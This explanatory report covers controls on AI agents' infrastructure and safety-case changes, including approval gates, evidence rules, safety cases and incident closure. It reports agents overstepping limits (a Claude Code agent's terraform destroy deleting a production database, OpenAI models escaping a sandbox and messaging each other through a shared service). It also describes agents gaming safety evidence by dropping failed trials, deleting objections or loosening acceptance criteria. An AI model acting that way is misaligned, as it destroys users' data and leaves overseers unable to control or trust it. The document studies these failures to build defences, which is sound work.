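A digest fixes which software runs but doesn't reveal what a change will do. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates cloud resources such as databases and networks from configuration files. It keeps a state file that links each name in the configuration to a real resource. Suppose an agent tidying up the shop's configuration proposes this edit:

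```diff
-resource "aws_db_instance" "db" {
+resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine            = "postgres"
   allocated_storage = 100
 }
```

One word changes and every setting stays the same. But by default, HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains, Terraform treats a new name as an instruction to destroy the old resource and create another. The computed plan, which lists the operations Terraform intends to perform, makes this plain:

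```text
aws_db_instance.db will be destroyed
aws_db_instance.orders will be created
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would be empty. To keep the existing one, the agent has to add a block that records the move:

```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.db
  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
}
```

With a `moved` block in place, the plan should show a move, with nothing created or destroyed, according to HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform*. These blocks accumulate over the years and look like clutter, but if an agent removes one while some installation still uses the old name, Terraform will again plan to delete the resource there.

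The reviewer needs to see the plan as well as the edit, and the executor has to apply that same plan. HashiCorp's hosted service doesn't guarantee this in its usual workflow. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* explains that opening a pull request produces a speculative plan, which nobody can apply. After the merge, the service computes a second plan and applies it immediately if the owner has turned on automatic application. The second plan could include a deletion that wasn't in the first.

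A saved plan closes most of this gap. The service never applies a saved plan without confirmation and discards it if the state changes first. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform checks for such changes using the serial number of each state version, so a plan computed from version 57 works only while 57 is the latest.

The test can be too strict, as a user in the same thread found when another run made a saved plan stale without changing anything. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, so the reviewer has to compute a new plan and compare its text with the old one, a workaround from *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. The test also misses changes that someone makes to the database by hand, outside Terraform, because the serial number stays the same.

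Approving a command is weaker still, since its effect depends on the state file. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes how he learned this in February 2026. He had run Terraform on a new computer without the state file, and it had begun creating duplicates of existing resources. While his Claude Code agent was deleting the duplicates, it switched to an older state file that listed the live infrastructure of his course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`. Grigorev let it run because destroying the duplicates with the tool that had created them seemed logical. The command deleted the live database and its snapshots, and Amazon Web Services needed 24 hours to restore them. A destruction plan would have listed the database before anything was deleted. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

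The cause of an AWS outage in December 2025 is disputed. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is right.

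### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

A digest ties approval to an image, and a saved plan ties it to a set of operations. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes also tying approval to the evidence and conditions behind the decision. In this design, the agent has no production credentials. It sends proposals to an "airlock", which certifies or rejects them, and a broker carries out those it certifies.

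Software turns the proposal into a contract, a structured description of the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to reverse it. Another program gathers evidence, such as test results and the current configuration, and computes a digest of it. Each approver signs the contract and the evidence digest together, so nobody can reuse the approval for another change or with newer evidence. *OpenKedge* (2026), an earlier design from the same project, defines a contract more simply as an action, the resources it may affect and a time limit.

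The airlock then calculates a risk score for the contract C:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

B is the blast radius (how much the change could affect), P is the extra privileges the change needs, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is the difficulty of reversing the change, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the five weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements.

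A sum can hide one extreme risk. Suppose each of the five factors has a weight of 1 and is scored from 0 to 5. Deleting a small database might score 5 for irreversibility and 1 for everything else, for a total of 9. A change that scores 2 on every factor totals 10, so it ranks as riskier. He and Yu partly address this with policies that can require a stricter route for a whole class of actions, whatever the score.

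The score, together with policy and local law, determines the level of autonomy:

| Level | Example | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Nothing, since the agent can only read |
| L1 | Batch of restarts | A person submits the agent's draft |
| L2 | Restart of a service that stores no data | Automatic policy check |
| L3 | Rollback or automatic scaling | Evidence and a vote by several validators |
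| L4 | Firewall change or log export | The same, plus signatures from human operators |
| L5 | Deletion of audit logs | Agents may not do this |

The validators are separate programs that examine the contract and the evidence, then sign their votes. They have no credentials for the target system, so a compromised validator can vote for a bad change but can't make the change itself.

### A generated patch from proposal to release

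One of He and Yu's case studies follows an agent that has written a bug fix and wants to deploy it to a Kubernetes cluster:

1. The contract contains the changes to the source code, the target service and a rollback plan. A proposal without a rollback plan fails.
2. The evidence consists of the build's provenance, test results and vulnerability scans.
3. The score determines the route. A low-risk canary release, which exposes the new version to a few users first, needs only the validators' votes. A change to privileged code or to a database's structure also needs human operators.
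4. The airlock confirms that the patch fits the service's interface definitions and collects the votes and signatures. Failed tests or unapproved dependencies block the release.
5. The airlock signs a certificate containing the contract, the evidence digest, the score, the route and the approvals. It also states which identity may carry out the change, during what period and under which version of the policy.
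6. The broker checks the certificate and deploys the certified manifest using an identity restricted to that task. It then monitors the release and records the outcome.

If the checkout patch adds a column to the orders database, it goes to human operators for approval. They see the contract, a summary of the evidence and the validators' findings instead of a long transcript of the agent's reasoning. He and Yu expect this to make careless approval less likely, but they acknowledge that operators under pressure may still sign negligent changes. The evidence digest shows which test results the operators had, but not whether those results justify the release. Safety cases answer that question with explicit rules.

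The case study describes a design, not a real deployment, but He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on 500 contracts, including 150 for patches, rollbacks and manifest updates. Three engineers had labelled the correct decision and route for each contract. The researchers ran the set five times on one workstation, with simulated target systems.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 ms |
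| Median time with three validators | 185 ms |
| Median time for the broker's checks | 0.15 ms |
| Routes that matched the engineers' labels | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals | 68.2% |

The automatic checks add little delay, but these times exclude the wait for a human reviewer. If a team now sends 100 changes a day to reviewers, the reduction would leave about 32. The routing score implies about 16 misrouted contracts in each run, but it doesn't distinguish needless reviews from dangerous changes that skipped review. If the unsafe rate covers all 2,500 attempts, ten unsafe contracts were admitted. Calculating the share of unsafe contracts caught would also require the total number of unsafe contracts.

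### Why a morning approval can fail in the afternoon

Suppose the certificate for the checkout patch is valid from 09:00 to 17:00, and the team schedules the release for 15:00, when the shop is quiet. Any of these events would make the broker refuse it:

| What happens after the approval | Why the broker refuses |
|---|---|
| A colleague renames a column the patch uses | The live database no longer matches the evidence |
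| The security team bans a library in the patch | The certificate names an old policy version |
| Operators suspend releases because of an intrusion | The certificate's revocation number is out of date |
| The release slips to 17:30 | The certificate has expired |

The approval may have been correct at 09:00 in every case. An expiry time limits how long such changes can go unnoticed, but three of these four events occur before the certificate expires. A shorter period would help, but operators would have to approve the same patch again whenever a release is delayed.

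Revocation works through a counter that He and Yu call an epoch. The broker executes a certificate only if two conditions hold:

certificate's epoch = current epoch, and execution time ∈ validity period

If the airlock issued a certificate in epoch 41 and an intrusion moves the counter to 42, the broker rejects the certificate. Operators can cancel all pending certificates this way without listing them, though harmless changes then need new certificates too. If the broker can't determine the current epoch, it refuses all L3 and L4 changes. In the prototype, 95% of epoch changes reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. Revocation can't undo a finished release, but it marks the release for investigation and repair.

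The broker makes these checks immediately before the write because the airlock's own check is hours old by then. A tiny gap remains between the broker's check and the write. For a single record, a conditional write closes this gap because the database accepts the change only if the record still has the version the broker checked. An exact match isn't practical for evidence that varies constantly, such as server load, so He and Yu let policy define how much the live system may differ. That margin has to allow normal variation while still letting the broker detect the renamed column.

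### What existing admission controllers check

Organisations can get part of this protection from tools they may already run:

| Tool | What it can enforce | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes validating policies | Rules about a manifest's contents, such as requiring a digest | Complex rules or outside facts may need a separate service |
| Sigstore's controller | Signatures and signed statements about tests or scans | By default, covers only parts of the cluster that opt in |
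| Kyverno | Signatures, and replacement of tags with digests | Can't detect that a tag moved after review |
| HashiCorp's hosted Terraform | Approval and policy checks on the computed plan | The plan on the pull request isn't the one applied |

A signature check also gives little protection if the cluster then starts the image by its tag. SUSE therefore tells policy developers to make sure containers start from the digest the check returns. For Terraform, HashiCorp can send the computed plan to an outside program before anyone applies it, so a team could automatically block any plan that destroys a database.

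An image's signature doesn't show that a person approved the manifest that deploys it. A team could record and check approval with Sigstore, which accepts custom statements signed by named identities. The team's review system would sign a statement that a reviewer had approved the image with a given digest, and the controller would require that statement. It would cover only the image, so the team would need further rules for the program's permissions and other settings. Mutating controllers may also change those settings after the review, so Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends validating the final version.

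The same guide describes the drawbacks of these checks, many of which run as webhooks, separate services that the cluster calls during a request. Each mutating webhook adds delay, and operators should retest it before every Kubernetes upgrade. If a webhook fails, the cluster by default rejects the requests that webhook should have checked, including valid ones. A badly configured webhook can prevent its own server from restarting. SysEleven, a hosting provider, has seen failing webhooks overload a cluster so badly that attempts to repair it timed out. Kubernetes recommends using its built-in policies where possible because they need no separate server.

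Digests also take work to maintain, because each rebuilt image needs a new line in the manifest and another review, whereas a tag can pick up a security fix without any edit. Evidence goes out of date as well. Sigstore's sample policy accepts vulnerability scans between two fixed dates in 2022, so a team using this approach would have to keep moving the dates forward.

### Emergency changes

Most organisations need a faster approval route for emergencies, such as an overnight checkout failure that would cost a shop hours of sales if the fix waited for the normal approvals. An agent could misuse this route. Kubernetes' image-checking interface lets whoever sends a request attach a "break-glass" note with a ticket number, asking to override the policy. Kubernetes passes the note to the checking service without validating it. An agent that can write manifests could therefore write the note too,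 so the checking service has to confirm the ticket and the person behind it. HashiCorp's Terraform instead uses a separate permission, pausing a change that fails certain policies until a user with the right to override them approves it. Only named people on call should have that right.

He and Yu argue against bypassing the gate at all, because a bypass removes the evidence and the link to an accountable identity. They would send the emergency change through the same system with a narrower scope and a short-lived certificate. They don't say how long the certificate should last. For the shop, a certificate limited to one service and 30 minutes might be enough to return to the previous image, with any extension requiring a second person's agreement. Even a rollback deserves a quick check for known security flaws in the older image.

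This route fails if the emergency has also disabled the gate. A broker that can't reach the revocation service blocks the high-risk changes that might restore that service. The shop therefore needs a credential that works without the broker, stored where no agent can read it. Using it should trigger an alarm, and the team should replace it afterwards so that it doesn't become a permanent way around the gate.

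The next day, someone who didn't make the change should review everything done under the emergency authority, using the evidence the normal route would have required. Such a review is mandatory in He and Yu's proposal. If it reveals abuse, operators cancel pending certificates and disable the keys involved.

The reviewer also has to compare the manifest with the running system. If the engineer repaired the cluster by hand, the synchronisation program may restore the broken version because the manifest still specifies it. Terraform's refresh-only mode records changes made outside Terraform in its state file without altering resources. But the team must also update the configuration, or the next ordinary plan may include changes that undo the repair.

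## Deciding what evidence may enter a safety case

In He and Yu's deployment design, a digest fixes which test results the operators had when they signed. Somebody still has to argue that those results show the system is safe enough, and a safety case is that argument in writing. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it has to be defensible as well as structured. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that writing the argument out can help developers and outsiders spot its weak points, but this only works if an agent's edits leave those points visible.

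### How a safety case fits together

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless cart to carry laundry through its corridors. A small part of the safety case might look like this:

```text
Claim: the cart is safe enough to carry laundry in this hospital
  Claim: it stops within 1.5 m of detecting a person
    Evidence: braking test, software 3.2, 300 kg load, dry floor
    Objection (open): nobody has tested the ramp to the laundry
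  Claim: it detects people in its path
    Evidence: trials with adults, children and wheelchair users
  Claim: staff can stop it by hand
    Evidence: inspection of the emergency button
```

The top claim depends on the three below it, and each of those depends on evidence. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A defeater is an objection that would undermine a claim. The claims apply to one system in one setting. A company's general risk management policy is a separate document, though a safety case can show how the company followed it.

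An agent could damage this case with edits that leave it complete and well written:

- **Stale evidence.** The developer releases software 3.3, which changes the brake timing. The agent updates the version number throughout the case and leaves the old test result in place.
- **A test of another version.** The agent files a better result under the braking claim, but it comes from a smaller cart with a 150 kg load.
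- **An inflated summary.** The agent rewrites "stopped within 1.5 m on a dry floor" as "stops within 1.5 m on hospital floors".
- **A deleted objection.** While tidying up, the agent removes the note about the ramp because a newer braking test passed. That test didn't include the ramp.

A reviewer who opens the test report can see that the test used the wrong load or left out the wet floor. A deleted objection is harder to spot because the finished page doesn't show that anything was removed. Comparing the old and new versions would reveal the deletion, but the reviewer would still have to work out whether the new test had answered the objection.

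### Six steps from a file to a permitted change

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, sets out rules for when evidence may count towards an engineering decision. He calls the design the Agile-V Assurance Spine and applies it to software, firmware and circuit boards. It doesn't replace GSN, which records how evidence supports a claim. The Spine determines whether a particular item may count for that claim at the moment of a decision. Koch includes revisions of documents among the things it can control, so a team could put changes to a safety case through the same six steps:

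1. **Present.** A file of braking results exists.
2. **Structurally complete.** The file has every required field, such as the software version, the load and the result.
3. **Sufficient.** The passing items together cover everything the claim requires, and no other result contradicts them.
4. **Admissible.** The evidence concerns this exact cart and software under the current rules, nothing it depends on has changed, and the person or program that checked it was independent enough.
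5. **Eligible for the gate.** Every required claim has admissible evidence, someone with the right authority has approved the change, and the team has dealt with the known risks. Anything unresolved has a valid exception.
6. **Authorised to take effect.** Just before the write, the executor confirms that the artifact and rules are unchanged and that the approval is still valid, unused and meant for this action.

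Passing one step doesn't imply passing the next. An agent that reports "test results attached" has established only that a file is present. Koch also separates permission to make a change from whether the change was made. If the connection fails during the write, the change may or may not have gone through, so the system has to check and record the result instead of assuming success.

The fourth step deals with stale evidence. Each item has a list of changes that would invalidate it, which may include changes to the source code, requirements, hardware, tools or environment. For example, changing the brake timing invalidates the braking test but not the inspection of the emergency button. If the list is incomplete, Koch's rule is to repeat more tests rather than assume that nothing relevant changed. This is safer, but a team with poor records might have to repeat the braking trials after a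 change to the cart's display.

### What a source can establish

For the third step, Koch gives each kind of source a profile, which is a list of the properties its evidence may establish. A property is a specific kind of fact, such as "a person with authority has decided". For an item of evidence e with a passing result, the rule is:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here properties(e) is the set of properties the item lists, and Cap(source(e)) is the set its source's profile allows. Only properties in both sets count. The profile comes from outside the evidence, so adding a line to a source's output can't expand the set its profile allows. For example, a unit test can't establish that a person with authority has made a decision, and a language model's review can't establish that a separate organisation has checked the work.

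The other rule determines whether a claim c has enough support:

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), taken over every passing e that supports c

Req(c) is the set of properties that claim c requires, ⋃ combines the trusted properties of all passing items, and ⊆ means that every required property must be in the combined set. The claim also fails if any item of evidence for it shows a failure or an error.

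Suppose the braking claim requires a passed test, validation for the intended use and a human decision. The team has a test log, a summary by the agent and a decision signed by an engineer.

| Evidence | Properties it lists | Properties its profile allows | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log | Test passed | Test passed | Test passed |
| Agent's summary | Test passed, intended use validated | None of the three | Nothing |
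| Engineer's signed decision | Human decision | Human decision | Human decision |

The combined set contains "test passed" and "human decision" but not "intended use validated", so the claim fails. A busy reader could easily have accepted it, because the file contains a passed test, a sentence stating that the cart is validated for hospital use, and a signature.

The test log establishes that the cart met the limit in a test on a dry floor. The agent's summary may help the engineer navigate the results, but it adds no evidence. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out the limits of each mechanism, including signatures. A signature shows that a particular key signed the record, and a recorded approval shows that someone made a decision under a stated policy. Neither shows that the decision was wise or that the approver understood its consequences.

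To complete the claim, the team could run trials in the hospital's own corridors, on wet floors and among people, and submit the report through a source whose profile covers intended use. If the cart then overshoots on the ramp, that failure blocks the claim even if 59 other trials passed. Koch includes this condition so that a good result can't hide a bad one.

His strict version of the profile rule goes further than the formula by rejecting any item that lists a property outside its source's profile, instead of ignoring the extra property. If the software that uploads the test log wrongly added "human decision", the team would lose a genuine test result until someone corrected the upload. That's inconvenient, but the rejection also alerts the team that the software is listing a property it shouldn't.

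### Results that never reach the gate

The rule about contradictions applies only to results the gate receives. An agent could leave out the failed ramp trial, or repeat a test until it passes and submit only the last attempt. Every item in the file would still be genuine, and the claim would pass.

Brömme offers a partial remedy in the form of a coverage ratio:

coverage = M / N

Coverage is M/N, where N is the number of records that a separate policy or schedule says should exist, and M is how many of those have at least one validated record. If the test plan lists 60 trials and the file contains results for 57, coverage is 0.95 and somebody should ask about the other three. N has to come from the plan, because if it comes from the agent's own log, the missing trials are counted in neither N nor M and coverage is 1. Even a true value of 1 shows only that the expected records arrived, and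 doesn't reveal extra attempts that the plan never listed.

The team can protect objections the same way, by keeping its list of open objections where the agent can't edit it. The gate can then require an answer to the ramp question even if the draft no longer mentions it.

### How independent a check has to be

Koch grades checks in five classes. At I0, the agent checks its own work in the same session. At I1, the check runs in a fresh session, which reduces the influence of earlier reasoning. I2 requires a separate verifier role with requirements and test inputs that the author can't alter. I3 requires an authenticated person or system that can't modify the work, the policy or the criteria. I4 requires a qualified person or team from outside the organisation or unit that did the work.

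A second call to a language model doesn't reach class I3 just by using another prompt or model, because the same agent process may still be able to change the file under review or the criteria. The required class depends on the claim. A fresh session might be enough to check that every test report has a date, while the braking claim would justify review by an engineer from another team.

### Why the criteria stay fixed during verification

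Even independent checkers can reach the wrong conclusion if someone changes the limit they check against. Suppose the limit for stopping on a wet floor is 1.5 metres and the cart takes 1.7. An agent asked to prepare the safety case could propose raising the limit to 1.8 metres, perhaps citing a published standard for slow vehicles. All the results would then pass without any test record being false.

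Koch prevents this by freezing the baseline when verification starts:

B = (R, C, ρ, π, P)

The five parts are the requirements, the acceptance criteria, the level of risk, the policy digest, and the profiles that state what evidence can establish. Anyone, including the agent, may propose a better limit during verification, but the new limit can apply only to a later round, after someone with authority has reviewed it and the team has tested it on cases set aside for this. The current round must end in a failure or a recorded exception.

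Once a criterion is frozen, the team can't quietly correct a mistake in it, such as 0.15 metres typed for 1.5. They can use Koch's exceptions instead, which take longer. A waiver suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time, and a concession accepts a known failure in one case. Either way, the gate records the result as `waived`, not as a pass, so a later reader can see that the cart didn't meet the limit. Deferring a question leaves it open and doesn't allow the change to go ahead. Nobody can waive the checks on identity or on whether the evidence belongs to this artifact.

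The frozen baseline is useful only if the agent can't reach it. The gate relies on information that Koch calls the Trusted Admission Context, which includes the accepted task, the artifact under review, the policy, the risk level, the critical risks and the controls that nobody may waive. All of this information and the profiles must be outside the agent's tool scope. If the agent could add the single line "intended use validated" to the profile for its own summaries, the calculation in the table would succeed without breaking either rule. If it could lower the recorded risk, it might replace the outside engineer with a fresh session of itself.

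### A design without evidence from production

The Assurance Spine is a design with a reference implementation and internal tests. Koch's software runs prepared cases, some that should pass and some that should fail, which shows that programmers can encode the rules and get consistent decisions. Koch acknowledges that he has no evidence from production, and the tests don't show that the rules work inside real coding agents or reduce defects. The published code for running agents lags behind the code for the admission rules, and his next priority is to join the two.

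He proposes a benchmark that would compare the full set of checks with weaker ones, such as accepting an agent's statement that it has finished or accepting any signed file. The test cases would include a correct test attached to the wrong version, an expired approval and a good result that hides a bad one. A later field study would measure missed defects, reviewers' time and delays. No one has run these comparisons yet, so the Spine's catch rate is unknown.

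The gate can confirm that an accepted source reported "intended use validated", but even better code won't let it judge whether the trials were any good. The people who write the profiles and decide which properties a claim needs have to make that judgement. If they leave wet floors out of the requirements, an admissible file can support a safety claim for an unsafe cart. Koch says the design doesn't protect against mistaken requirements or dishonest decisions by people with genuine authority. A signature at least shows whom to ask about such a decision.

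### When a signature transfers responsibility

A large industrial software company has used such signatures on documents that agents draft. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes the company's workflow for architecture documents, which explain how a system's parts fit together and why its designers chose that structure. The agent reads a repository of diagrams, templates and background files, then writes a draft. It proposes changes but never commits them to the main branch.

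The draft's author field names the agent until a human expert has reviewed the draft. In normal use, the field then names an engineer, who takes responsibility by signing. The architect responsible for the document signs for the accuracy of the diagrams and the reasons behind each decision. The chief architect or the system's owner then signs for its fit with the wider system. A revision history records what changed between draft and approval and which reviewer requested each change.

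These rules would suit a safety case well because two people with different knowledge share the work and each signature has a stated meaning. However, many of the workflow's quality controls are written instructions that the model has to interpret, so a team would need to enforce the ban on direct commits through the repository's permissions.

Klatt and colleagues compared 19 documents that people had written before the workflow with 13 that the agent had generated and nobody had corrected. On a scale of structural quality, the average rose from 58% to 89%. Some of the gain comes from better templates and background material, since the agent worked from folders that already contained the original inputs. The scores for individual qualities are more useful for judging how the method might carry over to safety cases:

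| Quality | Written by people | Drafted by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 78% | 100% |
| Consistency | 55% | 93% |
| Traceability | 44% | 79% |

Traceability covers the links from decisions to requirements and reasons, much like the links from claims to evidence in a safety case. It improved a great deal but remained the weakest quality. Seven of the 13 drafts didn't reference the tickets that held the requirements, because the agent couldn't access the issue tracker. Four contained an identifier for a component that didn't exist in the company's catalogue. In the workflow, the agent is instructed to mark gaps with a visible "TODO" instead of filling them with plausible text, so the reviewer can start with those gaps.

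The scale measures whether a document has the right structure, not whether the design it describes is sound. The researchers also scored the documents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that had written most of the drafts. Under Koch's classes, such scoring would be I1 at most.

Thirteen engineers and architects tried the workflow and then gave interviews. Eleven rejected using agent output that no person had reviewed. One warned that polished drafts could lead reviewers to skip the review, and a document that is complete except for a few missing links might have this effect. The signature makes a named person answerable for the links, but the study didn't measure how many wrong links the signers caught.

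### Language models as drafters and critics

Researchers are using language models both to write safety cases and to criticise them. A 2025 study generated a safety case for Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that ties the model's output to evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers automatic review of safety cases written in GSN, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers grading the objections that models produce.

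It is safer to let an agent raise objections to a safety case than to let it propose supporting evidence. If a model raises a useless objection to a claim about the cart's braking, an engineer spends a few minutes dismissing it. If it proposes the dry-floor braking test as evidence for a claim about all floors and nobody notices the mistake, the error becomes part of the case for releasing the cart. An agent can therefore have broad permission to add objections, provided it can't close or delete them, and much narrower permission to propose that a claim has enough support.

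An overall error rate for AI-written drafts would be a poor measure of this danger. The architecture documents scored 89% on average even though more than half had no ticket references. The figures to collect for a safety case are how many links lack adequate support and how many of those remain after review.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for their own models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.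 The document contains initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour, rather than a finished case for a particular model. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

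In July 2026, in one of the two incidents behind these rules, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during a security test. They reached the internet through an internal service for software packages, and they wrote files to it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. To support a claim that the agents were isolated, the evidence would have had to cover every shared service they could write to, as well as each agent's own sandbox.

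In the other incident, on 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the network's address system. As 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI has a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent drafting a safety case could easily turn that into "OpenAI can stop a misbehaving model within 35 seconds", which leaves out the time before the order. The company now halts a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. To support the broader claim, it would need evidence of how quickly and reliably that detection works, as well as a test of the 35-second halt.

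## Closing incident records in nuclear plants and cloud services

Stopping the training job in OpenAI's September incident ended the immediate danger, but the flaw that had let the agent reach an outside chatbot still had to be repaired and the repair checked. Closing the incident record at that point would have hidden the remaining work.

A wrongly closed report is unusually hard to detect because nobody has a reason to read it. The mistake may stay hidden until the failure happens again, and even then people may treat the second failure as a new one. By contrast, if an agent wrongly leaves a report open, an engineer reads it, finds nothing to do and corrects the status within minutes.

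### Four meanings of "resolved"

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, describes a payment service whose new release stores data in a cache that keeps growing. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout software keeps retrying, which slows them further. Restarting the program may help for a while but leaves the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but recovery is complete only when response times and work queues return to acceptable levels.

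An engineer could call this incident "resolved" at four different points:

| Status | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stopped | A restart has brought response times back to normal | The cache is filling again |
| Cause found | Engineers have traced the slowdown to the cache | The faulty release is still running |
| Fix verified | A corrected release has run through busy periods with steady memory | Another service may use the same code |
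| Record closed | Someone has ended work on the incident | They may have done so straight after the restart |

The steps in resolving an incident can happen in different orders. A rollback may stop the harm before anyone knows the cause, and a team may reasonably close a minor incident without ever finding it. Four separate fields would show that the cause was never found, whereas a single "resolved" field hides this. On GitHub, merging a pull request can close an issue before anyone has verified the fix.

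### Screening reports at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must identify and correct problems promptly, and each runs a corrective action programme to do so. Staff file reports on anything from a cracked pavement to a potentially unsafe operating condition. A typical plant may receive 10,000 or more reports a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the industry's trade association, NEI. A team of senior staff from several disciplines spends many hours each week screening them, and the utility Xcel has built machine-learning models to help.

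The fullest account of such tools, *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), is now mainly of historical interest. The software company Nuclearn wrote it for EPRI, the industry's research institute. It lists the decisions that software can make, including how severe a problem is, which group should handle it, and whether it needs a further check for possible reporting to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These decisions don't close a report, but they determine how closely anyone investigates it, so rating a problem too low can have much the same effect as closing the report.

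One utility in the EPRI report introduced its software gradually. For about a year, the software only filled in suggested answers for the screening committee. The utility then let about 10% of reports bypass the committee. EPRI expected plants to keep screening their most critical reports by hand. It also recommended rules that send certain reports, such as those written by auditors, to people regardless of the model's confidence.

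A design from the utility Exelon and its partners went further. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021), presented at an NRC workshop, describes a model that would estimate the probability that a report described a significant problem. Reports above 80% would go to the committee, those between 50% and 80% would go to an engineer, and those below 50% would get no further review.

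Only 0.1–0.2% of the reports in Alvey and colleagues' data described conditions adverse to quality, the industry's term for problems that could affect safety or compliance. A program that never flagged anything would be about 99.8% accurate, so they instead measured how many real issues the software missed and how many of its alarms were false. In testing, a neural network alone missed 6% of the issues, and 3% of its alarms were false. The full system missed only 2%, but 20% of its alarms were false. They preferred this balance because a false alarm takes up staff time, whereas a miss may have regulatory consequences.

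EPRI argues that plants should compare software with people rather than with perfection. It puts people's accuracy at 95–99% on most decisions, a figure it calls anecdotal. The comparison is fair in principle, but average accuracy isn't enough, because an average gives an error about cracked pavement the same weight as one about a safety valve.

EPRI's method for choosing how confident the software must be has a similar weakness:

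minimum confidence = cost of a wrong decision / (cost of a wrong decision + saving from a right one)

With EPRI's example figures of $2,400 and $100, the minimum confidence is 96%. If one wrong decision in 1,000 also led to a $10 million loss, the average cost of a wrong decision would rise by $10,000 to $12,400, and the minimum confidence would rise to 99.2%. A plant that has never had such a loss could easily leave it out of the calculation. However, EPRI recommends starting with a stricter threshold than the formula gives, partly because models' stated confidence is often inaccurate.

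### The present position in the nuclear industry

AI is now common at US nuclear plants, but there is little evidence of its benefits. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consultancy ScottMadden, counts more than 60 deployments, about 60% of which are in use without any measured operating benefit. ScottMadden's research includes a survey completed in February 2026. Screening software can classify reports, recommend where to send them and pass exceptions to people. ScottMadden suggests that plants should now ask whether every report still has to reach the committee, but gives no error rates to help them decide.

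Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) lists automation of these programmes as an area of recent research progress. The newer generative tools are mostly advisory. In *AI in Action* (March 2026), Czeszumska presented a troubleshooting chatbot that produces a table of evidence for and against an explanation, with references to the source pages, but an engineer still has to decide what is wrong with the equipment.

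EPRI reported in 2022 that the NRC welcomed the technology and planned a framework for it. Early signs were that the framework would focus more on systems that directly affect the plant than on administrative processes such as report screening.

### Two silent closures in 10,000 reports

Suppose a plant receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are important (a higher share than in Exelon's data), and closes every report that the software doesn't flag. If the software flags 98% of the important reports, as in Exelon's test, the plant silently closes two important reports a year.

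If 20% of the alarms are false, the software flags about 123 reports, so people would read those instead of all 10,000. But the two important reports are among the roughly 9,877 closed ones and have the same status as the rest.

### Investigators without write access

In cloud services, agents now investigate failures as well as sort reports. Meta uses an agent system called Diviner on the infrastructure behind its recommendations and rankings. The system is purely advisory (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). A lead agent plans the investigation and gives separate questions to worker agents, each with a small set of tools. The surrounding software removes known tools for changing systems or publishing results. Each service the agents query also checks their permissions, because some of the remaining tools may not be read-only everywhere.

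Diviner also has rules about what a search result can prove:

| Result of a search | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Records found | A finding, after a check of their source and time range |
| Valid search, no records | Absence of the symptom, but only within the range searched |
| Invalid search or permission denied | Nothing |
| Timeout or service failure | Nothing |

These rules matter for closure because an agent can easily mistake a failed search for one that found no problems. If a search of the payment service's error log times out, an agent without them might report that there were no errors. Diviner instead marks each possible cause as supported, refuted or unresolved. If it reaches its deadline without an answer, it returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps.

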